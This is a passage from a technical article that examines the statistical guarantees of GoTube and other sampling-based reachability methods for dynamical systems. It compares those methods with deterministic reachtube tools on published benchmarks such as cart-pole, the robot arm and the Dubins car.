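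The actual joint confidence depends on how the failures are related. SLR draws fresh samples at every time step, so its failures are independent. If each region had exactly a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all 50 were correct would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%.

GoTube carries its samples forward from one time to the next. If they miss an important part of the surface at one time, they will often miss it at neighbouring times too. The failures therefore tend to occur in the same runs, and the joint confidence is probably much higher than 7.7%. But the proof doesn't account for this dependence. If each region is correct in exactly 95% of runs, the whole tube could be correct in anywhere from 0 to 95% of them.

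### Between the steps and inside the solver

Even if all 50 regions were correct, they would cover only 50 moments. The confidence level does not apply to the times between them, whatever the value of γ.

The confidence level also assumes that the computed trajectories are the true ones. The solver tolerances of 10⁻¹⁰ in *stochastic_reachtube.py* limit the estimated error of each internal step, but not the total error at the end of a trajectory, because the flow can amplify errors from earlier steps.

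Whether solver error matters depends on the time horizon. In the toy equation dx/dt = x − x³, suppose the solver makes an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ on the trajectory that stays at zero. By time 10, the flow has amplified the error about 22,000 times, to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is still negligible. After about 23 time units, the computed state is well on its way to +1 or −1 while the true state is still zero, even though the solver met its tolerance at every step.

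For a short cart-pole run in double precision, this is probably the least serious of the gaps, because the initial radius of 0.0001 is a million times larger than the tolerance. Long runs of unstable systems are more concerning. In a figure caption, Gruenbacher and colleagues describe the executions of the Dubins car as chaotic, and they extend its tube to 40 seconds. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so a user should at least repeat such a run with a stricter tolerance and compare the results. Agreement would be reassuring but wouldn't prove a bound on the error.

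### What a proved enclosure adds

A deterministic overapproximation contains every reachable state at every listed time, so there is no error probability to add up over the regions. If the solver also encloses the states between the listed times, as the 2018 version of LRT does, the proof covers those as well. A validated solver, such as the one in LRT-NG, also accounts for its own numerical errors.

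The user can also choose freely among proved tubes. If ten settings produce ten proved tubes, the user can keep the narrowest or intersect all ten, and the result still contains every reachable state. With ten stochastic tubes that each have a true confidence of 99%, the intersection has a guaranteed confidence of only 90%, because any of the ten may be wrong.

A proved enclosure also holds against an adversary who has seen it, because no starting point in the ball leads outside the tube. With a stochastic tube, an adversary who knows which starting points the program sampled can search the rest of the ball for one that leads outside.

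These advantages depend on correct mathematics and software, and they have little value if the tube blows up. It therefore matters how much of the stochastic guarantee we can repair.

### Which gaps can be closed

To get a joint confidence of 1 − γ for a whole tube of k regions, a program can use an error probability of γ/k for each region. In the cart-pole example, this is 0.05/50 = 0.001, which only about doubles the number of samples for caps of a fixed size.

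The extreme-value lemma is a bigger obstacle, since it would now need about 66 million maxima at each time step. Taking the largest observed quotient as Δλ gives the same statement about random pairs with about 33,000. That makes the number manageable, but the statement still doesn't apply to x*.

A program could cover the times between regions by using Grönwall's inequality, a standard result for differential equations. The inequality implies that the distance between two trajectories grows by at most a factor of e^(Lh) during a time h, where L is a Lipschitz constant of f near the tube. With L = 10 and h = 0.02 seconds, this factor is about 1.22, so the program could follow the centre continuously and make each region 22% wider. Interval arithmetic can often bound L easily, because L depends only on f and not on the flow over the whole horizon.

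A program could account for solver error by integrating each sample with a validated solver, as LRT-NG does for the centre, and enlarging the tube's radius by the proved error bounds. The boxes enclosing each sample's solution would grow through wrapping, but they start from single points and stay much smaller than boxes started from the whole initial ball. The main drawback is that validated solvers are slower and harder to run on a graphics processor.

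**The stopping formula.** The program can fix the radius of the caps before it draws the samples that count towards coverage. It first draws a pilot batch and records its largest distance m̄0. Given a proved upper bound λ on the stretching factor over the whole ball, it sets

r0 = (μ − 1) · m̄0 / λ.

It then draws N new samples. If any of them lands within r0 of x*, the true maximum is at most m̄ + λr0, which is no more than μm̄ because m̄ is at least m̄0. The radius no longer depends on the new samples, so the probability that all N land outside it is exactly (1 − p(r0))^N.

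In the twelve-dimensional example, a pilot batch of 1,400 samples typically gives m̄0 ≈ 0.83. With μ = 1.1, the corrected rule then requires about 3 × 10¹³ samples, which is too many to run in practice. With μ = 1.5, it requires about 750,000, which is feasible on a graphics processor. The confidence level would then be valid, but the tube would be wider.

In two or three dimensions, a program could instead check whether the caps cover the entire surface. If they do, and λ is a proved bound, the region is certain to contain the reachable set.

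The estimate of Δλ is the hardest gap to close, because no number of random pairs can rule out a small region with a much larger stretching factor. A program could search for large difference quotients near the farthest samples, where an underestimate would matter most. This would catch some errors that random pairs miss, but it would not prove a bound.

A proof needs information about the flow between the samples. Interval arithmetic can provide it by bounding the second derivative of the flow, but this brings back the loose bounds that made SLR too slow. Computing the bounds only over small caps might work better, though high dimensions would require a very large number of caps.

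One can instead state the guarantee conditionally. If Δλ is at least the true Lipschitz constant of the stretching factor, the tube contains the reachable set with the stated confidence. One can prove this with the corrected stopping rule, using a global bound on the stretching factor derived from Δλ. The user then has to judge whether the condition is plausible for their system.

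## Other guarantees that sampled trajectories can give

GoTube's guarantee is hard to prove because it covers every starting point in the initial ball. A few hundred trajectories from the same simulator are enough for a valid guarantee about most starting points, without derivatives or Lipschitz bounds. Other sampling methods try to cover every starting point, but they need more knowledge of the system or far more samples.

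### The largest of 459 distances

In the simplest method, we choose a probability distribution over starting points, such as the uniform distribution on the initial ball. We draw N independent points from it, simulate them to time tj and use their largest distance from the propagated centre as the region's radius. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the region contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the trajectories that this distribution produces.

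To see why, let q be the distance that a random trajectory exceeds with probability ε. A ball of radius q misses a fraction ε of the trajectories. Our ball misses more than that only if its radius is below q, which requires all N sampled distances to be below q. This happens with probability (1 − ε)^N.

To cover 99% of trajectories with 99% confidence, we need 0.99^N ≤ 0.01, which means N ≥ ln 0.01/ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2, or 459 samples. This number doesn't depend on the dimension because the argument uses only each trajectory's distance from the centre. The only assumption is that the samples are independent draws from the chosen distribution.

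Higher confidence takes few extra samples. Reducing the error probability from one in a hundred to one in a billion raises the number of samples from 459 to 2,062. Covering more of the trajectories takes many more samples. To be 99% confident of leaving out at most one trajectory in a million, about 4.6 million samples are needed.

The method also extends to a whole tube without splitting the error probability between the regions. A pilot batch provides a typical distance sj for each time tj. For each of 459 new trajectories, we divide its distance at each listed time tj by sj and keep the largest ratio. Let R be the largest of these 459 ratios. The tube has radius R · sj at time tj. With 99% confidence, at least 99% of trajectories stay inside this tube at all listed times. GoTube's proof gives only a separate confidence for each region.

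The disadvantage is that the guarantee still allows up to 1% of trajectories to leave the tube and doesn't limit how far they go. A machine that starts 10,000 times could leave the tube about 100 times.

### How far away the missed trajectories can be

In the twelve-dimensional linear example from the previous section, the distance of a trajectory is |x₁| and the true maximum is 1. If we draw 459 starting points from the surface of the ball, the largest distance is typically about 0.78. Only about 0.15% of trajectories end farther away, so the region easily meets the 99% guarantee, but the farthest trajectory ends 0.22 outside it. In two dimensions, the largest distance from the same number of samples would be almost exactly 1.

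Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, show how this effect depends on the dimension. Let h(x) measure how far the trajectory from x ends outside the tube, with h negative if it ends inside. Suppose that h changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that h is positive on at most a fraction ε of a unit ball in n dimensions. They construct a function with these properties whose maximum is

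L · ε^(1/n).

For L = 1 and ε = 0.01, this maximum is 0.1 in two dimensions and 0.68 in twelve, because a ball that holds 1% of the volume of a twelve-dimensional unit ball has a radius of 0.68. Reducing the maximum to 0.1 in twelve dimensions would require ε = 10⁻¹² and about 4.6 × 10¹² samples. SLR needs a similar number, 4.0 × 10¹², when its caps have a radius of 0.1 δ0.

Dietrich and colleagues conclude that turning a mass guarantee into a certain one requires both exponentially many samples and a Lipschitz bound. They point out that anyone with such a bound can often compute a conventional overapproximation instead.

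In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) measured the geometric error directly on simulated robot arms with two, three and four links (four, six and eight state variables). They used the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. With N uniformly drawn samples, the error fell roughly as N^(−0.28), N^(−0.21) and N^(−0.17), respectively. At these rates, halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples in four dimensions and 65 times as many in eight. An adversarial method, which adjusts the starting points to find more informative endpoints, reduced these factors to about 7 and 23, but they still grew with the dimension.

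The same paper proves that no method can avoid exponential growth if it uses only the endpoints of independent samples. The proof compares two initial sets, each a ball with a small hole in a different place, and shows that the endpoints are rarely enough to tell which set they came from. This result is less relevant to reachtubes than it seems, because a reachtube user already knows the initial ball and only wants to enclose the reachable set, so the holes don't matter. The function that Dietrich and colleagues construct is more relevant to this problem.

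In October 2026, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues extended their analysis to contracting systems. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* replaces the ordinary Lipschitz constant of f with a one-sided constant c, which is negative if all trajectories approach each other. For a fine target accuracy, the number of samples that suffices scales with the horizon T as e^(ncT). With n = 12 and c = −0.5, each additional unit of time reduces this number about 400-fold. A stabilising controller can thus make sampling much easier, although the number still grows exponentially with the dimension when the target accuracy is fine enough.

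### Fitting an ellipsoid to the samples

A ball around the propagated centre can be a poor fit for a stretched reachable set. Devonport and Arcak (2020), in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, let the samples determine the shape and position of the region too. Scenario optimisation replaces a condition on a whole probability distribution with the same condition on a finite number of samples, called scenarios. Here the program simulates N trajectories, records their endpoints z1, …, zN and finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains them all:

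minimise −log det A, subject to ‖Azi − b‖ ≤ 1 for every i.

The matrix A sets the ellipsoid's shape and size, and the vector b sets its position. The optimization problem is convex, so standard solvers can find the global optimum.

The resulting guarantee has the same form as before. With confidence 1 − γ, the ellipsoid contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the trajectories. But an ellipsoid has many adjustable parameters, so it can fit the samples closely while missing other trajectories. In n dimensions, the symmetric matrix A has n(n + 1)/2 free entries and b has n, and the required number of samples is

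N = (1/ε) · (e/(e − 1)) · (ln(1/γ) + n(n + 1)/2 + n),

rounded up. For n = 12, there are 78 + 12 = 90 parameters. With ε = γ = 0.01, the last bracket is 94.6, and the formula gives 14,967 samples. If the ellipsoid's axes must be parallel to the coordinate axes, only 24 parameters remain and 4,526 samples are enough. In 100 dimensions, the unrestricted ellipsoid needs about 815,000 samples, so the number grows only quadratically.

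The formula is also somewhat conservative. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) uses a sharper binomial bound, which requires only about 11,300 samples for the 90 parameters. With a single parameter, the same bound requires exactly 459.

Devonport and Arcak tested their method on a simulated exoskeleton that helps its user stand up. The model has six state variables and twelve parameters that depend on the user's weight, which could vary by 5%. For ε = 0.05 and an error probability of one in a billion, the formula required 1,510 trajectories. Simulating them took 76 minutes, and fitting the ellipsoids took 24 seconds. On 46,052 new trajectories, the ellipsoids for the three checked times contained 99.7%, 99.3% and 99.6% of the endpoints, above the required 95%.

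The uncertain weight did not affect the number of samples, because the formula contains only the dimension of the state. The method can include sensor noise or wind in the same way, by drawing them at random for each simulation. GoTube's guarantee does not cover such disturbances.

A user can avoid the extra samples by fixing the ellipsoid's shape and centre before the final sampling. A pilot batch can determine both, and 459 new trajectories then determine only the scale. The shape may be slightly worse than the optimal one, but the guarantee is just as strong.

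### Testing a finished tube

The holdout method separates the two tasks completely. The user first builds a tube by any method, then simulates M new trajectories and counts how many leave it. If k of them do, the bound on the missed fraction is the largest ε for which the probability of seeing at most k failures,

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(M, j) · ε^j · (1 − ε)^(M − j),

is still at least γ. Here C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the M trajectories. With no failures, the sum is just (1 − ε)^M, so 459 successful tests again give 99% coverage with 99% confidence.

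In their 2025 paper, Dietrich and colleagues compared this holdout test with a "wait-and-judge" method, which fits to all the samples and then removes them one at a time to see which ones affect the result. They first tried both methods on the Duffing oscillator, a two-dimensional system that can behave chaotically. With 3,000 trajectories and an error probability of one in a billion, wait-and-judge took about 22 minutes and gave ε = 0.035. The holdout test, which used half of the trajectories for fitting and half for testing, took 10 to 15 seconds and gave ε = 0.018.

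They also tested a complete reachtube for a two-dimensional linear system, counting a trajectory as a failure if it left the tube at any listed time. Of 1,500 test trajectories, 138 failed, which gave ε = 0.144. This guarantee is weak but covers the whole tube, and the test showed that the fitted tube was too narrow.

The same test works on a tube from GoTube. If none of 459 new trajectories leaves the tube, the user has a valid mass guarantee regardless of errors in Δλ or the stopping formula. But the test can't confirm containment. In the twelve-dimensional example, GoTube's formula typically produced a radius of 0.91 instead of 1. A region with that smaller radius would pass the test more than 99% of the time, because only about one random trajectory in 75,000 ends outside it.

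The tube must also be fixed before the test. If the tube fails and the user widens it, the next test needs new trajectories. The user must split the permitted error probability across repeated tests.

### Conformal prediction and its two kinds of 99%

Conformal prediction also chooses a radius from sampled distances, but its usual guarantee is weaker. The program simulates K trajectories, sorts their distances from smallest to largest, and uses the one at position ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the radius. The next random trajectory then ends inside the region with probability at least 1 − α.

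For α = 0.01, 99 trajectories are enough, and the radius is the largest of their distances. The 99% coverage here is an average over all the samples the program might have drawn, so some samples give regions that cover more than 99% of trajectories and others give regions that cover less. With 99 trajectories, the region covers less than 99% in 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 37% of runs. The order-statistic bound uses the same rule for the radius but limits this share to 1%, which is why it requires 459 trajectories.

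Conformal results can also have a separate confidence level. Dietrich and colleagues (2026) show that conformal prediction then gives the same region as scenario optimisation with a single adjustable threshold, if the two methods use matching settings. The user can also discard the largest distances. With 662 samples, for example, using the second-largest distance as the threshold is enough for 99% coverage with 99% confidence.

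Researchers often apply conformal prediction to correct a learned model of the reachable set. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) uses it to check tubes from a neural network trained to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, whose solution describes which states can reach a target. According to Dietrich and colleagues, Lin and Bansal made a statistical error by setting α from the number of failures they had observed. The conformal theorem requires α to be fixed before anyone looks at the data.

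The correction makes the guarantee hold for every possible number of failures at once by dividing the error probability by K + 1. Dietrich and colleagues compared corrected conformal prediction with the holdout method on the Duffing oscillator. With 1,500 test samples and an error probability of one in a billion, the average bound on the missed fraction was 0.0280 for corrected conformal prediction and 0.0226 for the holdout method. With 15,000 samples, the bounds were 0.0084 and 0.0073. The correction loosens the bound by a tolerable amount, but the holdout method is simpler and gives tighter bounds, and Dietrich and colleagues recommend it for most uses.

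Navid Hashemi and colleagues apply conformal prediction to systems with random dynamics. They train a neural network to imitate the simulator, compute a reachtube for the network and widen it by a conformal bound on the network's prediction errors. The network's tube covers all its starting points, but the error bound holds only with a given probability, so the result is still a mass guarantee. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) adds principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Liu and colleagues report that this makes the widened tubes less conservative.

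### Padding the convex hull

Sampled trajectories can give a containment guarantee if a Lipschitz constant is known. In *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021) simulate trajectories from *N* starting points, take the convex hull of the endpoints (the smallest convex set that contains them) and widen it by a distance *a* in every direction.

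Let L be a proved Lipschitz constant of the flow from time zero to tj. The proof covers the surface of the initial ball with D patches of radius a/(2L). If every patch contains at least one sample, every surface point is within a/L of a sample, so its trajectory ends within distance a of a simulated endpoint. The padded hull therefore contains the endpoint of every trajectory that starts on the surface. These endpoints form the boundary of the reachable set at tj, and because the hull is convex, it also contains everything inside that boundary.

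If each sample lands in any given patch with probability at least p, the chance that some patch stays empty is at most

D · (1 − p)^N.

This is a valid error probability for containment, and it has none of the gaps in GoTube's proof. The sample size is fixed in advance, and L holds everywhere.

The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. If the padding is one tenth of Lδ0, the guaranteed radius from the mean value inequality, the patches have a radius of 0.05 δ0. For 99% confidence, this takes about 20,000 samples in three dimensions and at least 7 × 10¹⁶ in twelve. A loose bound increases the number further, because doubling L while keeping the same padding multiplies the twelve-dimensional number by more than 2,000.

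A hull needs more samples than a ball because it must have a sample near every part of the surface, while a ball around the propagated centre needs only one sample near the start of the farthest trajectory. But the hull can follow the shape of the reachable set, and Lew and colleagues found GoTube's enclosing ball more conservative than the hull in practice.

The later *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (2023) also estimates the convex hull instead of the reachable set. This is usually good enough for a reachtube, because the flow can bend the initial ball but can't split it or make a hole in it. The hull therefore adds space only where the reachable set curves inward. If the set is strongly bent, an unsafe region in that added space could still cause a false alarm.

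If the user only estimates L, the containment guarantee is conditional on that estimate, just as GoTube's is conditional on Δλ. Without a value for L, Lew and colleagues can still prove that the hull converges to the right set as the number of samples grows, but they can't say how close it is for a given number of samples.

### Learning how fast trajectories separate

DryVR, a verification tool for cars and other systems with several operating modes, learns the missing bound from simulations. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, assume that the engineer knows when the system switches between modes but has only a black-box simulator for its motion within each mode. For each mode, the tool learns a discrepancy function, which bounds the distance between two trajectories in terms of the distance between their starting points:

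‖χ(t, x) − χ(t, y)‖ ≤ K · e^(ct) · ‖x − y‖.

Dividing by ‖x − y‖ and taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into ln K + ct, a straight line in t. The tool can therefore plot the logarithm of the observed growth against time and find a line above all the points. It then simulates a few trajectories and widens each by the learned function to cover its neighbours. Unlike GoTube, this method needs no derivatives.

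By Grönwall's inequality, setting K = 1 and c to a Lipschitz constant of f is always valid. But *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) warns that the resulting tubes grow very quickly even for moderately large constants. With c = 10, for example, the bound grows by a factor of about 22,000 in one unit of time. A learned function can be much tighter because it reflects how the trajectories actually behave.

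Fan and colleagues report that 15 to 20 simulated trajectories usually gave a function correct for nearly 100% of simulations. They describe the reachability algorithm as sound provided the learned function is correct. This condition has the same weakness as GoTube's estimate of Δλ, since a function that is right for almost all random pairs of trajectories can still be wrong for the farthest one.

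The number of trajectories needed to learn K and c does not have to grow with the dimension, because the line always has two parameters. The later verification can still take a lot of computation. The tool narrows the tube by splitting the initial set into smaller pieces, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the dimension, as it does with the deterministic tools.

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) note in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* that discrepancy functions can be hard to obtain from trajectories.

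### When the test conditions change

A mass guarantee applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. If the density of real starting points is nowhere more than K times the density of sampled ones, the missed fraction can grow from ε to at most Kε. This bound is useful when K is close to 1, but K can be huge when the state has many dimensions.

Suppose the samples are uniform over a twelve-dimensional ball, but the real machine always starts in a smaller ball inside it with half the radius. The smaller ball has only 1/4,096 of the volume, or about 0.02%, so a tube that misses 1% of the sampled distribution could miss every trajectory of the real machine.

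Robust versions of conformal prediction, such as the one Hashemi and colleagues use in their 2024 paper, widen the region to allow for a limited change in the distribution. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) considers changes measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The user still has to decide in advance how large a change to allow.

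A valid containment guarantee holds for any distribution of starting points within the initial ball. But neither kind of guarantee covers a change in the system itself unless the user included that change in the analysis.

The table compares the methods, with sample numbers for twelve dimensions, 99% confidence and, for mass guarantees, 99% coverage.

| Method | Type of guarantee | What the user must know | Samples and dimension | If starting points follow another distribution |
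|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance | Mass | How to draw independent starting points | 459 in any dimension | Coverage can fall to zero |
| Ellipsoid by scenario optimisation | Mass | The same | 14,967; grows quadratically | Coverage can fall to zero |
| Holdout test of a fixed tube | Mass | The same | 459 in any dimension if none fails | Coverage can fall to zero |
| Standard conformal prediction | Mass, averaged over samples | Past and future trajectories come from the same distribution | 99 in any dimension | Coverage can fall to zero; robust versions allow a chosen amount of change |
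| Padded convex hull | Containment | A proved Lipschitz constant of the flow | At least 7 × 10¹⁶ for 10% padding; grows exponentially | Still valid inside the initial ball |
| DryVR | Containment if the learned function is correct | When the system switches modes | 15 to 20 trajectories for learning in the reported tests; splitting the initial set grows exponentially | Still valid inside the initial ball if the learned function is correct there |
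| GoTube with a corrected stopping rule | Containment if Δλ is large enough | The equation and its derivatives | Grows exponentially for a fixed μ | Still valid inside the initial ball if Δλ is large enough |

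## How tight the tubes are and how far they scale

In the worst case, guaranteeing from samples that a tube contains the reachable states takes an enormous number of trajectories in high dimensions. GoTube nevertheless finished most of its published tubes within an hour, and its tubes for neural controllers are much narrower than those from deterministic tools. However, the published comparisons measure tubes by volume, and a tube can also have a smaller volume because it misses reachable states.

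### The benchmark results

Gruenbacher and colleagues ran GoTube on a workstation with 12 virtual processors, 64 gigabytes of memory and one GPU, and limited most runs to an hour. They set μ to 1.1 and took the systems, initial radii and time horizons from the LRT-NG tests. They measured tightness by the average volume of the tube's regions over the time horizon.

Nearly all the figures for the deterministic tools in the GoTube comparison match Neubauer's table of the LRT-NG tests, so they probably come from those earlier runs. The exception is LRT's volume on the Van der Pol oscillator, which is 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ in the GoTube comparison but 3.7 × 10⁻³ in Neubauer's table. This looks like a copying error. The GoTube comparison also leaves out the cart-pole with a linear controller and the 17-dimensional quadcopter, both of which LRT-NG completed.

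On the cart-pole with a neural ODE controller, LRT-NG's average volume is 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ and GoTube's is 1.2 × 10⁻³³, more than three million times smaller. This sounds more dramatic than it is. A ball of radius r in n dimensions has the volume

V = c · rⁿ, with c = π^(n/2) / Γ(n/2 + 1),

so a volume V corresponds to the radius r = (V/c)^(1/n). In twelve dimensions c is about 1.335, and the two radii are 0.0061 and 0.0018. GoTube's tube is therefore about 3.5 times narrower.

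The table applies this conversion to GoTube at 99% confidence and to the deterministic tool whose tube has the smallest volume. For an ellipsoid, the radius is that of a ball with the same volume. The conversion gives most weight to the times when a tube is widest, because it starts from an average of volumes.

| System (dimensions) | Smallest deterministic volume | GoTube volume | Deterministic radius | GoTube radius | GoTube radius relative to deterministic |
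|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator (2) | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ (Flow*) | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0056 | 0.0052 | 0.94 |
| Van der Pol oscillator (2) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ (Flow*) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1.0 |
| Dubins car (3) | 0.045 (Flow*) | 0.026 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Robot arm (4) | 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ (LRT-NG) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0020 | 0.0027 | 1.3 |
| Cardiac cell (2) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ (LRT-NG) | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.000034 | 0.00012 | 3.4 |
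| Cart-pole, neural ODE controller (12) | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ (LRT-NG) | 1.2 × 10⁻³³ | 0.0061 | 0.0018 | 0.29 |
| Cart-pole, liquid time-constant controller (12) | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ (LRT-NG) | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ | 0.0020 | 0.00092 | 0.47 |

Gruenbacher and colleagues count GoTube as the best tool on three of the five classical systems, although it only ties with Flow* on the Van der Pol oscillator. LRT-NG is better on the robot arm and much better on the cardiac cell. In their discussion, they claim that GoTube outperformed the symbolic (deterministic) techniques in all cases, but their own results contradict this. GoTube's clear advantage is on the two neural controllers.

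### Tightness works in one direction

As in SLR, a radius of μm̄ with μ = 1.1 is at most 10% larger than necessary for the chosen centre and metric. In twelve dimensions, the volume can therefore be up to 3.1 times as large as necessary. Apart from solver error, these limits are certain after any number of samples, even if the stopping formula or the estimate of Δλ is wrong.

But there is no equally certain guarantee that the radius is large enough. In the twelve-dimensional linear example from earlier, the true maximum is 1, and a single random sample typically has a distance of about 0.2. A program that stopped after that sample would return a radius of 0.22, and its region would rank as the tightest in almost any comparison based on volume, despite having about one hundred-millionth of the volume it needs.

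GoTube's typical result in that example is a radius of 0.91, which is also too small and gives a region with about a third of the volume of the smallest correct one. A run that finds the right answer returns a region with 1 to 3.1 times that smallest volume, so the faulty run looks better when judged by volume.

GoTube's cart-pole volumes may therefore be smaller than LRT-NG's because LRT-NG's interval bounds are loose, or because GoTube misses some trajectories. The first is very plausible, given how interval errors accumulate, but comparing volumes can't rule out the second. One way to test coverage would be to run GoTube several hundred times on a system with a known reachable set and count how many tubes contain it. Gruenbacher and colleagues report no such test.

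Any correct region with the same centre and metric must have a radius of at least the sample maximum, m̄. A deterministic tool provides a proved upper limit, so the two together bound the smallest correct radius without any confidence level. For the neural ODE cart-pole, dividing GoTube's radius by 1.1 gives a sample maximum of 0.0016. If GoTube and LRT-NG had used the same metric, the smallest correct radius would lie between 0.0016 and LRT-NG's 0.0061, and LRT-NG's tube would be at most 3.8 times too wide.

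### Higher confidence adds no safety margin

In these benchmarks, a 99% tube is at most slightly wider than a 90% tube. On the Brusselator, the Van der Pol oscillator and the robot arm, the two volumes are identical to the printed precision. On the neural ODE cart-pole, the average volume rises from 9.9 × 10⁻³⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻³³, an increase of less than 2% in radius. In a separate experiment at 95% confidence, the volume was 8.8 × 10⁻³⁴, smaller than at 90%.

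This happens because γ determines only when GoTube stops sampling. The radius is μm̄ at every confidence level, so it grows only if the additional samples include a more distant trajectory. The low value at 95% is probably due to chance, and Gruenbacher and colleagues don't report how much the volumes vary between repeated runs.

The liquid time-constant controller's volume changes more, rising from 2.6 × 10⁻³⁷ at 90% to 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ at 99%, which corresponds to a 5% larger radius. Both runs used the same μ, so the samples in the 99% run reached about 5% farther from the centre, half of the 10% margin that μ had added to the 90% tube. If the sample maximum is still rising like this, a user has reason to continue sampling, whatever probability the program has computed.

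### Why LRT-NG wins on the robot arm and the cardiac cell

The tightness factor alone can't explain GoTube's larger volumes on these two systems. If GoTube had used the same ellipsoid shapes as LRT-NG, the smallest correct radius could not have exceeded LRT-NG's, because LRT-NG's regions provably contain the reachable set. GoTube's volume on the four-dimensional robot arm would then be at most 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46 times LRT-NG's, but it is 3.2 times as large. On the two-dimensional cardiac cell, the limit would be 1.21, but the actual ratio is nearly 12.

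If both tools measured volume the same way, GoTube must have used less suitable shapes. Its definitions describe ordinary Euclidean balls, and the settings in *TubeDAgger* include ellipsoids as an option, so the published runs may have used balls. The cardiac cell results fit this explanation. The initial disc has an area of 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ and GoTube's regions average 4.3 × 10⁻⁸, while LRT-NG's ellipses shrink to about a tenth of the initial area.

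A user could then obtain smaller regions by turning on ellipsoids. Euclidean balls would also leave large differences between the sampled distances, and GoTube's stopping formula can be too lenient when those differences are large.

Gruenbacher and colleagues examined the robot arm further by splitting the horizon and enlarging the initial ball. The last column converts their volumes to a ratio of radii.

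| Time interval | Initial radius | LRT-NG volume | GoTube volume | GoTube radius relative to LRT-NG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.5 s | 0.005 | 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 |
| 3.5 to 40 s | 0.005 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.97 |
| 10 to 40 s | 0.005 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.36 |
| 0 to 2.5 s | 0.05 | 9.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.26 |
| 0 to 0.1 s | 0.5 | 2.26 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The reachable set of the robot arm shrinks quickly, so the first 3.5 seconds contribute more than 95% of either tool's average over 40 seconds. LRT-NG has the lower average over the full 40 seconds because its tube is tighter then. After ten seconds, GoTube's tube is almost three times narrower than LRT-NG's. For a system that spreads out over time, the average would mostly reflect the end of the run.

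GoTube also does better with the larger initial balls, though these tests cover only short intervals. The test with a radius of 0.5 lasts a tenth of a second. GoTube's region has a volume of 0.45, almost exactly 1.46 times the initial ball's 0.31. Nearly all of that increase comes from μ, so the set itself has barely changed size. LRT-NG's region has more than seven times the initial volume. This shows that a large ball loosens the interval bounds almost immediately, but it is little evidence of how GoTube performs with large balls over useful horizons.

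### Longer time horizons

GoTube's strongest result is the length of its tubes. When Gruenbacher and colleagues extended both neural cart-pole tests to ten seconds, with μ = 1.1 and 95% confidence, LRT, CAPD, Flow* and LRT-NG all produced infinite or undefined values. GoTube's tubes stayed finite, with average volumes of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the neural ODE controller and 8.7 × 10⁻²¹ for the liquid time-constant controller, equivalent to radii of 0.026 and 0.021.

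These radii are more than 200 times the initial 0.0001. At most 10% of each radius can be overestimation, because the rest is the distance of a simulated trajectory from the centre. With a deterministic tool, one would suspect that much of the growth was overestimation. If the regions were Euclidean balls, at least one simulated trajectory of the neural ODE cart-pole was 0.023 from the centre at some point. Small disturbances therefore do grow in this system, though the tube can't prove that they grow no further.

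On the Dubins car, the tubes from LRT-NG, Flow* and CAPD blew up at around 20 seconds. GoTube's tube reached 40 seconds, using 20,000 samples and an hour of computation.

Gruenbacher and colleagues found that each time step after the first took about the same time to compute, so total computing time grew linearly with the horizon. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues confirmed this independently in tests for their own tool, NNVODE. On their computer, GoTube took 183, 1,591 and 3,066 seconds for cart-pole tubes of 0.1, 1 and 2 seconds, or about 1,500 seconds of computing per simulated second. On a model with a fixed-point attractor, horizons of 0.5, 2.5 and 10 seconds took 14, 42 and 140 seconds, so growth was again nearly linear.

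LRT-NG, which doesn't use sampling, also runs in linear time because it performs a fixed set of operations per step. The deterministic tools fail because their regions become too wide, not because later steps take longer. GoTube avoids this problem, but its later steps may need more samples to be equally reliable. A cap's radius is roughly the gap μm̄ − d(x) divided by the stretching factor. If a linear flow doubles all distances, the gap and the stretching factor both double, so the caps stay the same size.

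In a nonlinear system, the distances between trajectories may stop growing while the stretching factor keeps rising. For dx/dt = x − x³, trajectories from the earlier starting interval are never much more than 2 apart, but the stretching factor at x = 0 is about 22,000 at time 10 and almost 500 million at time 20. In a system with several dimensions that behaves the same way, valid caps in the most sensitive places would shrink by the same factor, so covering those places would take far more samples.

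Yet the program finished the chaotic Dubins run with 20,000 samples. A constant time per step may therefore mean that the program accepted the samples it already had, even where the problem had become harder.

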